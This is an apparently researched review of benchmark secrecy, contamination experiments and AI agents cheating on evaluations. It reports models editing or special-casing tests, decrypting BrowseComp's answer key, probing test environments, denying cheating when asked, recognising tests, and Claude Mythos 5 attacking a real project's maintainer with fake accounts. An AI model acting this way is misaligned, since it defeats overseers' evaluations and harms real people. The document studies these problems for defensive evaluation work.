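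Truong and colleagues assume that the developer starts with the correct weights and moves gradually towards the mix of tasks it has seen. Its original belief counts as much as |F| observed tasks, so after m tasks the observed mix makes up a fraction m/(m + |F|) of its new belief. Putting this into the earlier bound limits society's loss to

4Bm / (m + |F|).

With 1,000 tasks in F and 10 drawn per round, the bound is 0.04B after one round and 0.36B after ten. Society can never lose more than B, because no model can be more than B worse than another on any task. The bound therefore becomes uninformative once m exceeds |F|/3, which happens here in round 34, or after about eight months on a weekly leaderboard. The next table shows the trade-off for a model whose performance across tasks has a standard deviation of 20 points.

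| Tasks drawn per round | Standard deviation of the score | Round in which the bound passes B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 points | 334 |
| 10 | about 6 points | 34 |
| 50 | about 3 points | 7 |

The guarantee runs out in round 34, but this doesn't prove that developers start gaming the test then. With the tighter factor of 2, the guarantee would last until round 100. Truong and colleagues write that the loss approaches 4B over time, but that is impossible if the loss cannot exceed B. In the long run, the developer learns the evaluator's pool and trains as if the evaluator had published it. In the example with four subjects, society loses about 15 points, or 0.15B, as a result. If the pool already matched society's needs, learning it would do no harm.

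The guarantee also depends on how firmly the developer holds its original belief. The theorem as stated weights that belief as one observed task, but the proof weights it as |F| tasks. With the smaller weight, the bound would exceed B after a single task.

### Correcting the pool

The evaluator can improve its pool by adding missing tasks, which it might learn about from user complaints, incident reports or audits. In the model, the evaluator finds one missing task per round and shifts a fraction ρ of its testing weight to that task and similar ones. If ρ is 0.1, about a third of the original mismatch remains after 10 rounds and an eighth after 20, plus some error because the corrections are imprecise.

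Correction also makes old observations less useful, so the developer's effective knowledge levels off at about k/ρ tasks, or 100 if k is 10 and ρ is 0.1. In the example with 1,000 tasks, the bound would then stay near 0.36B instead of falling to zero. An evaluator who corrects its pool quickly can therefore reveal more tasks.

Few benchmarks change that quickly. Truong and colleagues report that Stanford's HELM added only about 20 benchmarks in five years, while researchers produced hundreds every year. HELM is now in maintenance mode, so its correction rate is zero.

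Truong and colleagues tested the model in a simulation based on MMLU-Pro, a benchmark of multiple-choice questions. They used the answers of 48 AI models to 13,542 questions to estimate eight underlying skills, then built a pool of 400 tasks. The simulated evaluator knew only the 90 tasks that relied on four of the skills. When the evaluator published tasks, the developer neglected the other four skills, regardless of the number published. When the evaluator kept its tasks secret, a developer who knew about all eight skills and had enough sample tasks came close to the best result for society. A developer who knew only the evaluator's four skills could not train for the others.

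They then ran the game for 200 rounds. Without correction, the loss from leakage grew over time, and it grew faster when the evaluator drew more tasks per round. With correction, the loss rose and then fell. But it stayed below about 0.006, while society's average performance in the one-round simulations ranged from roughly 0.25 to 0.55. The effect was therefore in the direction the theory predicts, but the simulation gives little reason to expect a large one. It also provides no evidence about how real developers form their guesses, because the simulated developer followed the model's assumptions.

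Truong and colleagues also derive a formula for the best number of tasks per round, roughly σ√(ρ|F|) for large pools and fast correction, but it isn't yet a reliable guide. In two simulations, the formula gave about 10 and 12 tasks, while the best numbers were 3 and 34. In the second simulation, though, a wide range of numbers did almost equally well. The calculations also used a standard deviation of 1.4, but scores between 0 and 1 cannot have one above 0.5.

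### The developer's guess

The case for secrecy in the evaluation game depends on whether the developer's guess about the hidden tasks is close to what society needs. Truong and colleagues think this is plausible for leading developers, which have the resources to study new capabilities and build their own tests. But the developer must also believe that the evaluator knows as much as the developer does. A developer may know that medicine matters and still leave it out of training because it does not expect an evaluator staffed only by programmers to test it. Truong and colleagues acknowledge that developers' beliefs cannot always be measured, so an evaluator may be unable to check whether secrecy is helping.

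Evaluators also give clues through their published papers, sample questions and earlier tests. A published design, which Truong and colleagues recommend, is an even stronger clue. If the design limits the test to programming and mathematics, the developer no longer has a reason to prepare for medicine. Publishing the design doesn't cause this problem when the test covers everything society needs, and the evaluator can still hide which tasks it will draw.

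A school exam with a public syllabus and unseen questions is an example of partial disclosure. Students don't have to guess what society needs, because the syllabus lists it, and they can't safely skip a topic, because any of them could be tested. But an evaluator can list only the subjects it knows are important. Secrecy can give a developer a reason to prepare for tasks the evaluator has missed, but only if the developer has thought of them. Neither secrecy nor a syllabus gives anyone a reason to prepare for tasks that both the evaluator and the developer have missed.

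## Experiments that leak test items on purpose

Evaluators hide test items mainly to stop models from memorising them. Researchers measure how much memorising would raise a score by training two models in the same way, except that they add test items to one model's training data, and comparing the models' scores.

### Copies of a mathematics test

Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2026), in *Test Set Contamination of Generative Evaluations*, trained dozens of small language models on web text mixed with between 0 and 3,162 copies of MATH, a benchmark of 5,000 competition problems, including the worked solutions. The models had between 34 million and 344 million parameters (the numbers adjusted during training). They trained each model on 20 tokens, or word fragments, per parameter, a standard ratio for efficient training. The copies replaced ordinary text, so contaminated models got no more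 training than clean ones.

The clean models solved almost none of the problems. Scores stayed about that low with up to 10 copies, then jumped at around 100, where the models reproduced most of the solutions. Larger models gained more from the same number of copies. But 100 copies is a large amount, about 140 million tokens, which is 2 percent of the largest model's training text and 20 percent of the smallest model's.

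The gain came from memorising. Schaeffer and colleagues reworded the problems but kept the numbers, and separately changed the numbers but kept the wording. In both cases the contaminated models did no better than clean ones.

The researchers also measured each model's *loss* on the reference solutions, which is lower when the model gives the correct text a higher probability. As clean models were trained with more computing power, their loss fell along a curve that levels off at about 3.59. Almost every contaminated model got below that level, including models trained on a single copy. If the curve also holds for much larger models, no amount of clean training could reach a loss that low. The result matters less for a benchmark that counts correct answers, since one copy barely changed the number of problems solved.

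Longer training on new text diluted the copies and weakened their effect. Fine-tuning, a further round of training on a narrower task, also weakened it. When Schaeffer and colleagues fine-tuned the models on MATH's separate practice problems, the test loss fell for models trained on fewer than 10 copies and rose for those trained on more. The heavily contaminated models generally got better at new problems but forgot some of the solutions they had memorised.

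Randomness in the answers also had a large effect. At a *temperature* of 0, a model always picks the most likely next token, and higher temperatures make its choices more random. Raising the temperature from 0 to 1 roughly halved the scores of lightly contaminated models but cut those of heavily contaminated ones by a factor of up to 40. A model reproducing a memorized solution can make a mistake at any token, so it is less likely to complete a long solution. If it had a 99 percent chance of getting each token right, it would complete 37 percent of 100-token solutions but 2 percent of 400-token ones. In the largest model trained with 316 copies, the higher temperature cut accuracy by about 45 percent on solutions of up to 100 tokens and by almost 100 percent on those of 400.

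In the same experiment, Schaeffer and colleagues also found a fault in a widely used public grader. When they ran MATH's own reference solutions through it, it marked about 30 percent of them as wrong. Outsiders cannot run this check when an evaluator hides both the answer key and the grader.

### Multiple-choice items and later training

Far fewer copies are enough to raise scores on multiple-choice tests. For *How Much Can We Forget about Data Contamination?* (2024), Bordt, Srinivas and colleagues scattered questions and answers from seven benchmarks through the training text of models with up to 1.6 billion parameters. They kept another 10,000 questions out of the text for comparison. The table shows the percentage of questions each model answered correctly after training on 20 tokens per parameter.

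| Parameters | Questions not leaked | 4 copies | 12 copies | 144 copies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 124 million | 42 | 48 | 57 | 96 |
| 350 million | 45 | 56 | 70 | 96 |
| 774 million | 49 | 65 | 81 | 96 |
| 1.6 billion | 52 | 68 | 82 | 95 |

The 350-million-parameter model gained 11 points from 4 copies, while Schaeffer and colleagues' similarly sized model gained almost nothing from 10 copies of MATH. One likely reason is that a multiple-choice test only requires a model to rate the right option above a few wrong ones, whereas MATH requires it to write out a whole solution. At this scale, at least, a small leak raises scores more on a multiple-choice test than on one that requires written solutions.

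Bordt and colleagues also found that models forget leaked items if training goes on long enough. When they trained the smallest model on twice the standard amount of text, 12 copies of each leaked item raised the model's score by 18 points. At 15 times the standard amount, the gain was too small to detect. In another run they inserted all the copies early, then trained on new text equal to five times the standard amount, after which even items repeated 144 times gave no advantage. The new text mattered, because a model trained repeatedly on the same 100 million tokens never fully lost the advantage.

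The same happened in a larger model. Bordt and colleagues inserted four copies of four benchmarks partway through the training of OLMo-7B, an open model with 7 billion parameters, and its scores rose by 17 points on average. After another 13 percent of the remaining training time, 87 percent of that gain had disappeared.

Later experiments mostly support this result. *Train Once, Answer All* (2025) repeated the early-leak experiment and also found substantial forgetting, although 144 copies still had a statistically significant effect at the end. In *Hubble*, Wei, Godbole and colleagues (2025) trained models of 1 billion and 8 billion parameters on 100 billion or 500 billion tokens. They found that memorisation depends on how often an item appears relative to the size of the training text, and that models can forget items that appear only early in training.

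But a model can lose the higher score and still keep some of the leaked information. In *The Impact of Post-training on Data Contamination*, Kocyigit and Yildirim (2026) inserted five copies of two tests, GSM8K (grade-school mathematics problems) and MBPP (short programming tasks), near the start of a 25-billion-token training run. The contaminated models' advantage over the clean models rose sharply and then shrank almost to zero. The researchers then trained both groups further on practice problems that contained no test items. In almost every case, the contaminated models pulled ahead again, by about 2 to 4 points.

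After fine-tuning on worked answers, the contaminated models were ahead only on the leaked tests. After reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for correct answers, they also had a smaller lead on related tests that had not leaked, so part of the gain may have been real skill. The error margins account for the limited number of test items but not for variation between training runs, which matters for gaps this small. Still, an evaluator who finds no sign of a leak before fine-tuning cannot assume that there will be none afterwards.

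### Reworded items

Developers try to remove test items from their training data, usually by searching for long strings of words or characters that also appear in the test. Yang, Chiang and colleagues (2023), in *Rethinking Benchmark and Contamination for Language Models with Rephrased Samples*, showed how easily leaked items can get past such a filter. They had a language model reword each test item until the filter no longer detected it. They then fine-tuned models with 13 billion parameters on the reworded items and tested them on the originals.

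| Benchmark | Score before | Score after training on reworded items |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU, multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects | 54.8 | 85.9 |
| GSM8K | 28.7 | 95.3 |
| HumanEval | 36.0 | 81.1 |

On HumanEval, the fine-tuned model beat GPT-4, which scored 67.0. Translating test items also worked. After training on MMLU questions and answer options translated into Chinese, the model scored 80.9 on the English test.

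These gains seem to conflict with Schaeffer and colleagues' finding that memorising problems did not help once they were reworded. The difference may arise because Yang and colleagues used models almost 40 times larger, which already had enough language ability to match differently worded versions of the same question. Yang and colleagues also trained on the reworded items alone, for 16 passes, so the table shows how much someone could gain by deliberately cheating. It is weak evidence about the effect of a few stray paraphrases in a huge training set.

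Stray paraphrases of test items do turn up in training data. Yang and colleagues built a better filter, which finds the training examples most similar to a test item and uses GPT-4 to judge whether they match it. In samples of widely used training data, they found reworded versions of 8 to 18 percent of HumanEval's problems. They also found reworded versions of 21 of HumanEval's 164 problems in CodeAlpaca, a dataset written by an OpenAI model, so such items can get into training data without anyone copying the test.

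Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026), in *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, found many more. They searched the published training data of Olmo 3, a later model in the OLMo series, for examples that pose the same task as a test item, or a more general version of it. Every MBPP item had at least one such duplicate, as did 76 percent of the Codeforces problems they checked. No standard filter removed more than 6.5 percent of the duplicates. One MBPP item asks for a function that flattens a nested list. Programmers have written that function many times, so hiding the item would not keep equivalent tasks out of the training data.

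Spiesberger and colleagues then fine-tuned Olmo 3 on reworded versions of half the items in MuSR, a reasoning benchmark. The model's score rose from 66 to about 86 percent on those items and by just as much on the other half, which it had not seen in any form. It did not improve on a related benchmark of detective puzzles, though its score there was close to chance. Publishing half of MuSR and hiding the rest would therefore not have prevented this gain, because developers could train on the public half and raise the score on the hidden half too.

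In a more realistic test, reworded items made up 500 of 10,000 fine-tuning examples, and three models gained 10 to 11 points on the unseen half. The researchers took that rate from MBPP, whose tasks are unusually common, and found no natural duplicates of MuSR in the data they searched. Part of the gap for Olmo 3 arose because the clean model got worse during fine-tuning. The effect also varies between benchmarks. Reworded logic puzzles from ZebraLogic barely helped, and one way of rewording them lowered the score by more than 8 points.

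### CapBencher: a test with a known ceiling

If filters miss many leaks, an evaluator can instead design a test on which a leak shows up in the score. Ishida, Lodkaew and Yamane (2026), in *CapBencher*, do this by making it impossible for an honest model to expect full marks:

1. Change each question so that it has several correct answers. For example, "What is 6 × 7?" becomes "Work out 6 × 7, then add either 1 or −1, chosen at random". Both 41 and 43 are now correct.
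2. Pick one of these answers at random and store it permanently as the answer key. Suppose it is 43.
3. Publish the new questions and the key. The original answers stay private, since a key of 43 could come from either 42 or 44.
4. Score each model by how often it matches the key. A model that solves every problem still has to guess which answer the evaluator picked. With L equally likely answers per question, its expected score is 1/L.
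5. Check whether a model's score is too far above this ceiling to be luck. If it is, the model has probably learned the key.

Suppose a test has 500 items with two correct answers each, so the ceiling is 50 percent. The standard error of a perfect solver's score is √(0.5 × 0.5 / 500), or 2.24 percentage points. A score of 56 percent is 6 points above the ceiling, or 2.7 standard errors. A model that solved every problem without cheating would score that high only about 0.4 percent of the time. An evaluator who tests hundreds of near-perfect models would need a stricter threshold, because a few would reach 56 percent by luck.

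Ishida and colleagues trained Llama, Qwen and DeepSeek models on the published questions and answer keys. The models' scores rose above the ceiling, and larger models generally needed fewer passes through the data to exceed it. Models trained on the English items also showed signs of a leak when tested in other languages.

The method can also detect overfitting to a hidden test set. In another experiment, an automatic search combined three models in different proportions and kept the combinations that scored well on a version of GSM8K with a 50 percent ceiling. The search saw only overall scores. The original models scored between 40 and 41 percent, and the final combination reached 56.5 percent, above the ceiling. The Ladder tries to prevent this kind of feedback leakage, while CapBencher can only expose it.

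A model can cheat and still score below the ceiling. Suppose an honest model solves 60 percent of the 500 problems and never matches the key by accident. Its expected score is 30 percent, and doubling that to undo the cap gives the correct 60. If it then memorises the key for 100 items, it matches the key on all of those and on 120 of the other 400, for a score of 44 percent. That is still below the ceiling, but doubling it gives 88. Checking scores against the ceiling works best for catching cheating by models that were already close to solving the whole test.

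A developer could also pay experts to find the original answers and train on those, since doing so would never push the expected score above 50 percent. Or it could train on the key and have the model answer some items wrongly on purpose. Ishida and colleagues propose that a trusted evaluator check suspicious models against some of the private original answers. A model that has memorised 43 will do badly on this check when the correct answer is 42. The check again requires a hidden answer key, though the evaluator would use it less often.

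The cap also makes scores noisier. The standard deviation of the estimated original score rises from 1.1 to 2.7 points for GSM8K and from 0.3 to 1.2 for MMLU. This noise is tolerable when models' scores are far apart but makes close rankings less reliable.

### From planted leaks to commercial models

Planted leaks measure how a known amount of leaked test data affects a known model. They cannot show how often test items get into commercial training data, because the researchers choose how much to leak. They are also hard to repeat at commercial scale. *Evaluation data contamination in LLMs* (2024) points out that fine-tuning makes experiments on larger models affordable but shows less reliably what happens when test items are scattered through the original training text.

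Leaks are hard to detect by testing a finished model. *Excess Separability* (2026) reviews results from models whose training data contained one or two planted copies of a test. Every detection method scored within a few points of chance.

Developers know their own training data best, and *Benchmark Contamination* (2026) argues that whoever publishes a score should disclose what is known about leaks. *Correcting test set contamination by spiking the training data* (2026) proposes adding some test items to the training data on purpose, measuring how much they raise the score, and using the result to correct for other leaks. A developer could do this, but outsiders would need the developer's help.

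The experiments provide even less evidence about intent, since accidental and deliberate copies have the same effect on a model. The team behind *Gaperon* (2025), a family of French-English models, trained some versions on mixtures containing up to 75 percent benchmark data. These versions matched but did not greatly exceed leading models' scores, though the team stresses that this does not imply that the leading models' developers cheated. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* concludes that benchmark test sets have entered the training data of recent base models (models before fine-tuning), but their presence doesn't show whether anyone added them on purpose. Spiesberger and colleagues found exact copies of about half of ZebraLogic's test items in Olmo 3's reinforcement-learning data, even though the Olmo team had filtered its data and reported scores on that benchmark. The Olmo team has since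 fixed the error, which outsiders could find only because the data were public.

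## Hidden graders and answer keys: experiments and incidents

An evaluator who publishes a test's items can still hide the answer key or the grader. Hiding them doesn't stop a model from memorising solutions that have already leaked, but it does make it harder to find wrong responses that score well. Programming benchmarks are well suited to measuring this benefit because the grader is usually a set of software tests, which researchers can show to a model or withhold.

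### Tasks that no honest program can pass

*ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) gave models programming tasks whose tests contradict the written description. One task is to write a function that counts certain whole numbers between 10 and 20. The correct count is 2, but the altered test accepts only 3. The researchers told the models to follow the description, leave the tests alone, and stop and explain if a test was wrong. A model that passes has therefore broken its instructions, so the pass rate measures how often models cheat.

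Zhong and colleagues made 349 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, in which an *agent* (a model that works in many steps with tools such as a command line) repairs bugs in real open-source software. They made another 103 from LiveCodeBench, a set of short programming-contest problems. One version of each task changes a single expected value in the tests, and the other adds a test that contradicts an existing one.

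OpenAI's GPT-5 cheated on 76 percent of the SWE-bench tasks with one changed value and on 54 percent of those with contradictory tests. It cheated on only 2.9 percent of the LiveCodeBench tasks with one changed value. Some models edited the tests. Others wrote programs that detected a particular test and handled it as a special case, or that returned different results for the same input depending on how many times the test had called them.

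In these runs the agents could read and edit the tests. Zhong and colleagues then restricted access on the SWE-bench tasks. When the agents could read the tests but not change them, cheating fell most for models such as Claude Opus 4.1, which had mainly cheated by editing, though agents could still cheat by special-casing. When the agents couldn't see the tests at all, cheating fell to near zero, but they also solved fewer of the original, unaltered tasks, a loss that read-only access avoided.

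The near-zero rate partly follows from the experiment's design. Code passes an impossible test only by producing a particular wrong result, and an agent that cannot see the test has little chance of guessing that result. Hiding the tests took away the opportunity to cheat, but the experiment could not show whether it also made the agents less willing to cheat. Zhong and colleagues think that most of the few remaining passes came from programs written to cope with many possible tests.

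They also tried measures that leave the tests visible. The table shows cheating rates on the SWE-bench tasks with contradictory tests.

| Change | Models | Cheating before | Cheating after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Looser instructions | GPT-5 | 54% | 66% |
| Several submissions with feedback, instead of one | Average of all models | 33% | 38% |
| Option to report a faulty task and stop | GPT-5 | 54% | 9% |
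| Option to report a faulty task and stop | OpenAI's o3 | 49% | 12% |

The option to stop barely reduced honest performance, though it helped much less with Claude Opus 4.1. Instructions mattered even more on the contest problems, where the strictest wording cut GPT-5's cheating from 92 percent to 1 percent. An evaluator who needs to show the tests can therefore prevent a lot of cheating in other ways, but how well those methods work depends on the model.

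Evaluators can also show the agent the tests and look for cheating afterwards. Two Claude models that read transcripts of successful cheating caught 86 to 89 percent of it on the contest problems but only 42 to 65 percent on the SWE-bench tasks. In one transcript they missed, the agent had been asked to stop using outdated option names in database software. It instead gave the old names priority, as the altered test required, and justified this as "backward compatibility".

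### Why hidden tests also lower honest scores

An agent can lose points on hidden tests without having done anything wrong. A bug description may omit the name of a new function or the exact wording of an error message that the test requires. Some tests are also faulty, and the agent cannot report the faults because the tests are hidden.

*Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)* (2026) measures how much visible tests help agents that receive a series of requests to extend a piece of software. The agents worked on code written either by an agent or by people. In the first run, the researchers graded each request inside the agent's working environment, so the agent could read the tests for requests it had finished. In the second run, they graded a throwaway copy of the environment, so the agent never saw any hidden tests. The tests for the new behaviour in the current request stayed hidden in both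 runs.

The old tests alone raised scores by 4 to 5 percentage points for GPT-5.6 and Claude Fable 5. They let the agents see when a change broke something that had worked, as a human programmer normally could. They also revealed names and conventions that later tests relied on, which is closer to a leak, and the experiment doesn't separate the gains from these two effects.

The leak did not distort the comparison the researchers cared about, between building on agent-written code and building on human-written code. The difference between the two changed by −0.4 to 1.5 points, within the margin of error. Both groups had seen the same tests, so both scores rose by about the same amount. An evaluator who only wants to compare two conditions may tolerate a leak that would make the scores themselves misleading.

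Some evaluators use both visible and hidden tests and treat the difference in pass rates as a measure of gaming. In *SpecBench* (2026), agents develop large programs using visible tests that check one feature at a time, and are then graded on hidden tests that combine features. For a database program, the visible tests might check selecting, joining and grouping records separately, while a hidden test runs a query that does all three. *SpecBench* defines the "reward hacking gap" as the visible pass rate minus the hidden pass rate. Reward hacking is another term for exploiting a grader.

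But a program written without cheating can also pass the visible tests and fail the hidden ones. Features that work separately often fail when combined, and a programmer who has tested them one at a time may not notice. *Countdown-Code* (2026) warns that this gap alone does not prove cheating. Its researchers gave a judging model the solution and both sets of tests, and counted a solution as cheating only if it copied specific values from the visible tests or returned fixed answers that would not work elsewhere. They calculated the cheating rate only among solutions that passed the visible tests, because a model too weak to pass any would otherwise have appeared never to cheat.

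Hidden tests can become visible during ordinary development. *Test-Driven AI Agent Definition (TDAD)* (2026) describes a system that builds an agent from a written specification, using 40 to 70 percent of the tests as visible feedback and keeping the rest hidden. When the researchers use it as a benchmark, they generate new tests for every trial and keep the hidden ones fixed until the trial ends. Developers can also use it to build a product, in which case any hidden test the agent fails becomes visible and the system rebuilds the agent. This makes sense for improving the product, but passing that test later no longer shows how the agent handles unseen cases.

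Agents also try to guess what the hidden tests contain. *The Verification Horizon* (2026) lists ways coding agents game their tests. One agent shaped its date calculations around a setting it found in the visible tests. Other agents reasoned about hidden tests, or how the grading software would run, when choosing their final changes. Hiding the tests makes this harder, but an agent can still use what it knows about similar benchmarks.

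### Judges that reward an empty answer

Software tests check a program by running it, but open-ended writing tasks usually have no single correct answer, so many writing benchmarks use a language model as the judge. The judge reads two responses to the same instruction and picks the better one.

In *Cheating Automatic LLM Benchmarks* (2024), Xiaosen Zheng, Tianyu Pang and colleagues tested LLM judges with a "null model", which ignores the instruction and always returns the same text. They wrote that text to confuse the judge about what it was comparing. On AlpacaEval 2.0, a benchmark of 805 instructions with GPT-4 as the judge, the null model won 86.5 percent of its comparisons against a real model, after the benchmark's usual correction for length.

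The researchers assumed that a cheater would not have the benchmark's 805 instructions, so they refined their text on other, public ones. Hiding the instructions would not have stopped them, because a response that ignores the question works equally well on any question. They did use the published format in which the judge receives the two responses. An evaluator could hide that format or change it often, but a cheater who knows that the grader is a language model could still prepare a text that works on several likely formats.

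The judge was a 2023 model, so the 86.5 percent is weak evidence of how often the same text would work on current judges. The result still clearly shows a weakness that keeping test items secret cannot fix. Anyone who read a few of the null model's responses would notice the fraud at once, which is a reason to publish responses even when the grader stays secret. A developer who trains a model to write in a style the judge prefers would be much harder to catch, because each response would still look like a real answer.

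### BrowseComp's encrypted answers

Some evaluators want anyone to be able to run their test but don't want the answers to end up in training data. One method is to put a *canary string*, a long, unique code, in every file of the benchmark. Developers can then search their training data for the code and remove any file that contains it. This fails if developers don't search or if someone copies the questions without the code.

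Encryption needs less cooperation, because a program that collects web pages for training will store the scrambled text, which is useless to a model that merely reads it. BrowseComp uses this method but leaves the key public so that other researchers can run the test. The encryption protects against accidental contamination, but not against an agent that can search the web and write programs.

In one case reported by The Decoder, Claude Opus 4.6 processed about 30 million tokens of text from dozens of websites in twelve languages before it looked for BrowseComp's encrypted answers and decrypted them. After hundreds of failed searches, it began to suspect that such an oddly specific question came from a benchmark. When its web tool could not open the encrypted file, it found another copy elsewhere. It checked the decrypted answer with an ordinary search before submitting it, but in a second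 case it submitted the answer without checking it.

These were two of the 11 problems, out of 1,266, that the model solved by unintended means when it worked as a team of agents. Anthropic found them after improving its cheating-detection software, then blocked the leaks and reran the 11 problems. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), the model still solved 8 of them, and its overall score fell from 86.81 to 86.57 percent.

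That is a loss of three problems. A score of this size on 1,266 problems has a standard error of about 0.95 percentage points, four times the correction. Even if Anthropic had marked all 11 answers wrong, the score would have been 85.9 percent. The leaks Anthropic found therefore made almost no difference to the score as a measure of this model.

The correction was small for two reasons, neither of which has to hold in future tests. First, the model could solve most of the 11 problems honestly, so a weaker model might gain more from the same leaks. Second, the model cheated on few problems, but the file it decrypted held every answer, so an agent that kept notes from one problem to the next could have used that file to pass the whole test.

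The correction also covers only the cheating that Anthropic detected. Its original software missed these cases, and an improved version found three more on Humanity's Last Exam, a test of expert knowledge, which lowered that score from 53.1 to 53.0 percent. The new software flagged three answers from Opus 4.6's single-agent run on BrowseComp. Anthropic rechecked only the best-scoring configuration, and it applied a stricter rule to the single-agent answers, marking them wrong without running the problems again. The single-agent score also fell by three problems, from 83.97 to 83.73 percent.

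Looking for the answer key can also lower a score. The Decoder reported 16 further problems on which Opus 4.6 tried to find the benchmark's answers and failed for technical reasons. In four cases, the model searched for the benchmark instead of working out the answer, and never gave a usable response. It might have solved some of those problems if it had not suspected it was being tested.

Anthropic does not classify the behaviour as a safety failure, because nobody had told the model to limit its search. The lack of a restriction matters for judging the model's conduct but not for interpreting its score, because copying an answer from a key does not show how well the model can find facts.

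### Answers found through search

A model can find benchmark answers without decrypting anything if someone has posted them in plain text. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Search-Time Contamination in Deep Research Agents*, studied agents that search the web to answer questions on six public benchmarks. They distinguish three kinds of leak by severity: information about the benchmark, the context of a question, and the answer itself. They found that such leaks were widespread and estimated that the leaks raise scores by up to 4 percent.

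Cleaning the training data cannot prevent this, because the model finds the answer during the test. Wang and colleagues recommend isolated test environments, published records of each agent's searches and controlled access to the benchmark. A mathematics test is easy to isolate, but agents need web access for a benchmark of web research. Evaluators can block pages known to contain answers, as Anthropic did for BrowseComp, but they first have to find those pages, and new ones can appear at any time.

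The effect can be much larger on cybersecurity tests. These are often *capture-the-flag* challenges, in which the model has to break into a practice system and retrieve a hidden piece of text, the flag, which serves as the answer key. *Every Model Cheats* (Kouremetis, 2026), a study from the security company Dreadnode, ran 22 models on 23 tasks under three sets of instructions and checked all 1,518 runs for cheating.

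With ordinary instructions, the models passed 41.5 percent of the tasks on average but solved only 26.1 percent without cheating, so 37 percent of the passes involved cheating. Models cheated by searching the web for published solutions, reading files containing the flag and probing the software that ran the test. Cheating raised some models' scores as much as fivefold.

An earlier NIST audit found cheating in 0.3 percent of the logs from Cybench, a public cybersecurity benchmark. The two figures aren't directly comparable, because NIST's is a share of all logs and Kouremetis's is a share of passes. But the contrast shows the risk of assuming that a published pass rate is free of cheating because one audit found few problems.

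When the instructions listed forbidden methods and warned that cheating meant automatic failure, the cheating rate fell from 33.0 to 8.5 percent, but eight models still passed some tasks by cheating. Models that continued to cheat shifted from web search towards probing the test environment, so an evaluator who checked only for searches would have overestimated the improvement. Four models cheated more under some instructions, but with only 23 runs per model in each condition, such small increases could be chance.

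The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, reported in July 2026 that it had found cheating in all of its cyber capability evaluations. *最新安全评估报告* (茄子, 2026), a Chinese news report on the study, gives rates of attempted cheating for five models, ranging from 7.8 percent of runs for Claude Mythos Preview to 14.1 percent (67 of 475) for GPT-5.4. These rates include failed attempts, so they are not directly comparable with Kouremetis's share of passes. AISI checks runs by hand before publishing its results to make sure that cheating hasn't affected them.

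Asking the models whether they had cheated was not a reliable substitute for these checks, because most of the models did not admit it (Constantin 2026, *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated*). Reading their written reasoning did not reveal every case either. An evaluator who hides the answer key therefore also needs a record of what the agent did, such as which pages it opened and which files it read.

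### Recognising a test

Even an evaluator who keeps the items, grader and key secret may not be able to hide that a test is taking place. BrowseComp's questions were so specific that they were recognizable as test questions. The testing environment can contain clues too. In April 2026, AISI described an experiment in which it put OpenClaw, an open-source agent, in an isolated environment. Despite AISI's precautions, the agent identified the institute by name, inferred the identity of one of its human operators and reconstructed part of the institute's research history.

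Recognising a test can change a model's result on a safety test, though it does not help the model solve a mathematics problem. Transformer's *Claude Mythos knows when it's breaking the rules* describes how this complicated Anthropic's assessment of Claude Sonnet 4.5. The model was much better than earlier models at noticing tests, so researchers found it harder to tell whether it was well behaved in general or only because it was being tested.

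Claude Mythos Preview privately considered that it might be in a test in about 29 percent of transcripts from Anthropic's main set of behavioural tests, according to the Institute for Security and Technology's *What Anthropic’s Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk*. The share was higher in scenarios about resisting shutdown and working with little supervision, where reliable results matter most.

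For more recent models, Anthropic has used tools that examine a model's internal activity as well as its words. A judging model then scores each transcript from 1 to 10, and a score of 6 or more means that awareness of a test appears to have influenced something the model did. cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, compares the results:

| Model | Transcripts scoring 6 or more |
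|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 32% |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 35% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 36% |
| Claude Mythos 5.2 | 43% |

These figures do not show whether awareness of being tested made the models behave better or worse, or by how much. cheema criticises Anthropic for publishing almost no estimate of this effect for Mythos 5.2. One way to estimate it, which Anthropic tried with Opus 4.6, is to weaken the internal signals associated with recognising a test and then repeat the test.

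### AISI's investigation of Claude Mythos 5

A security incident in July 2026 showed that a model can also do harm because it treats real people as part of a test. AISI gave Claude Mythos 5 a capture-the-flag challenge with internet access. In one run, the model submitted malicious code to a real, unrelated open-source project. It created fake accounts to pressure the project's maintainer and called the people it was targeting "personas". Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that the model took unauthorised actions affecting real people or organisations in 9 of 43 runs.

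In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (AISI, October 2026), Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues examined whether the model had simply been mistaken about who was real. They replayed the incident with simulated tools, so nothing the model did could reach the internet. Before each replay, they edited the model's summary of its earlier work to add evidence that the maintainer was a real person outside the test.

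With about four pieces of added evidence, Mythos 5 usually answered, when asked directly, that an attack would harm a real person and was not allowed. But when it continued the task without being asked, it attacked in every sample, even with 16 pieces of evidence. Adding a section headed "DO NOT ATTACK" reduced the attacks to 3 of 25 samples.

The model often gave poor reasons for believing that the maintainer was simulated. For example, it concluded that the maintainer was an AI agent because the project contained a file of instructions for an AI coding assistant, though many human programmers use such files. Every clearly invalid argument that the researchers found favoured the conclusion that the target was simulated, which would have allowed the model to continue. Järviniemi and colleagues take this as evidence of "motivated reasoning", though they had little information about the training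 that might have caused it.

They then tested eight models in 100 simulated cybersecurity challenges to see how often the models would attack an outside party to reach their goal. The table shows how often each model tried to deliver malicious code to an outside party, and how often it wrote in its reasoning that its tool results were fabricated.

| Model | Tried to deliver malicious code | Stated that tool results were fabricated |
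|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 60% | Under 10% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 32% | 89% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8% | Under 10% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% | 24% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 1% | Under 10% |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% | Under 10% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0% | Under 10% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0% | Under 10% |

Järviniemi and colleagues distinguish two beliefs that could distort these results in opposite directions. A model that thinks its surroundings are simulated may attack because it expects no real harm, which could make it look more dangerous than it is. This problem particularly affects GPT-6 Astra, which correctly believed that the tool results were fabricated, so the researchers left it out of their replays of the incident.

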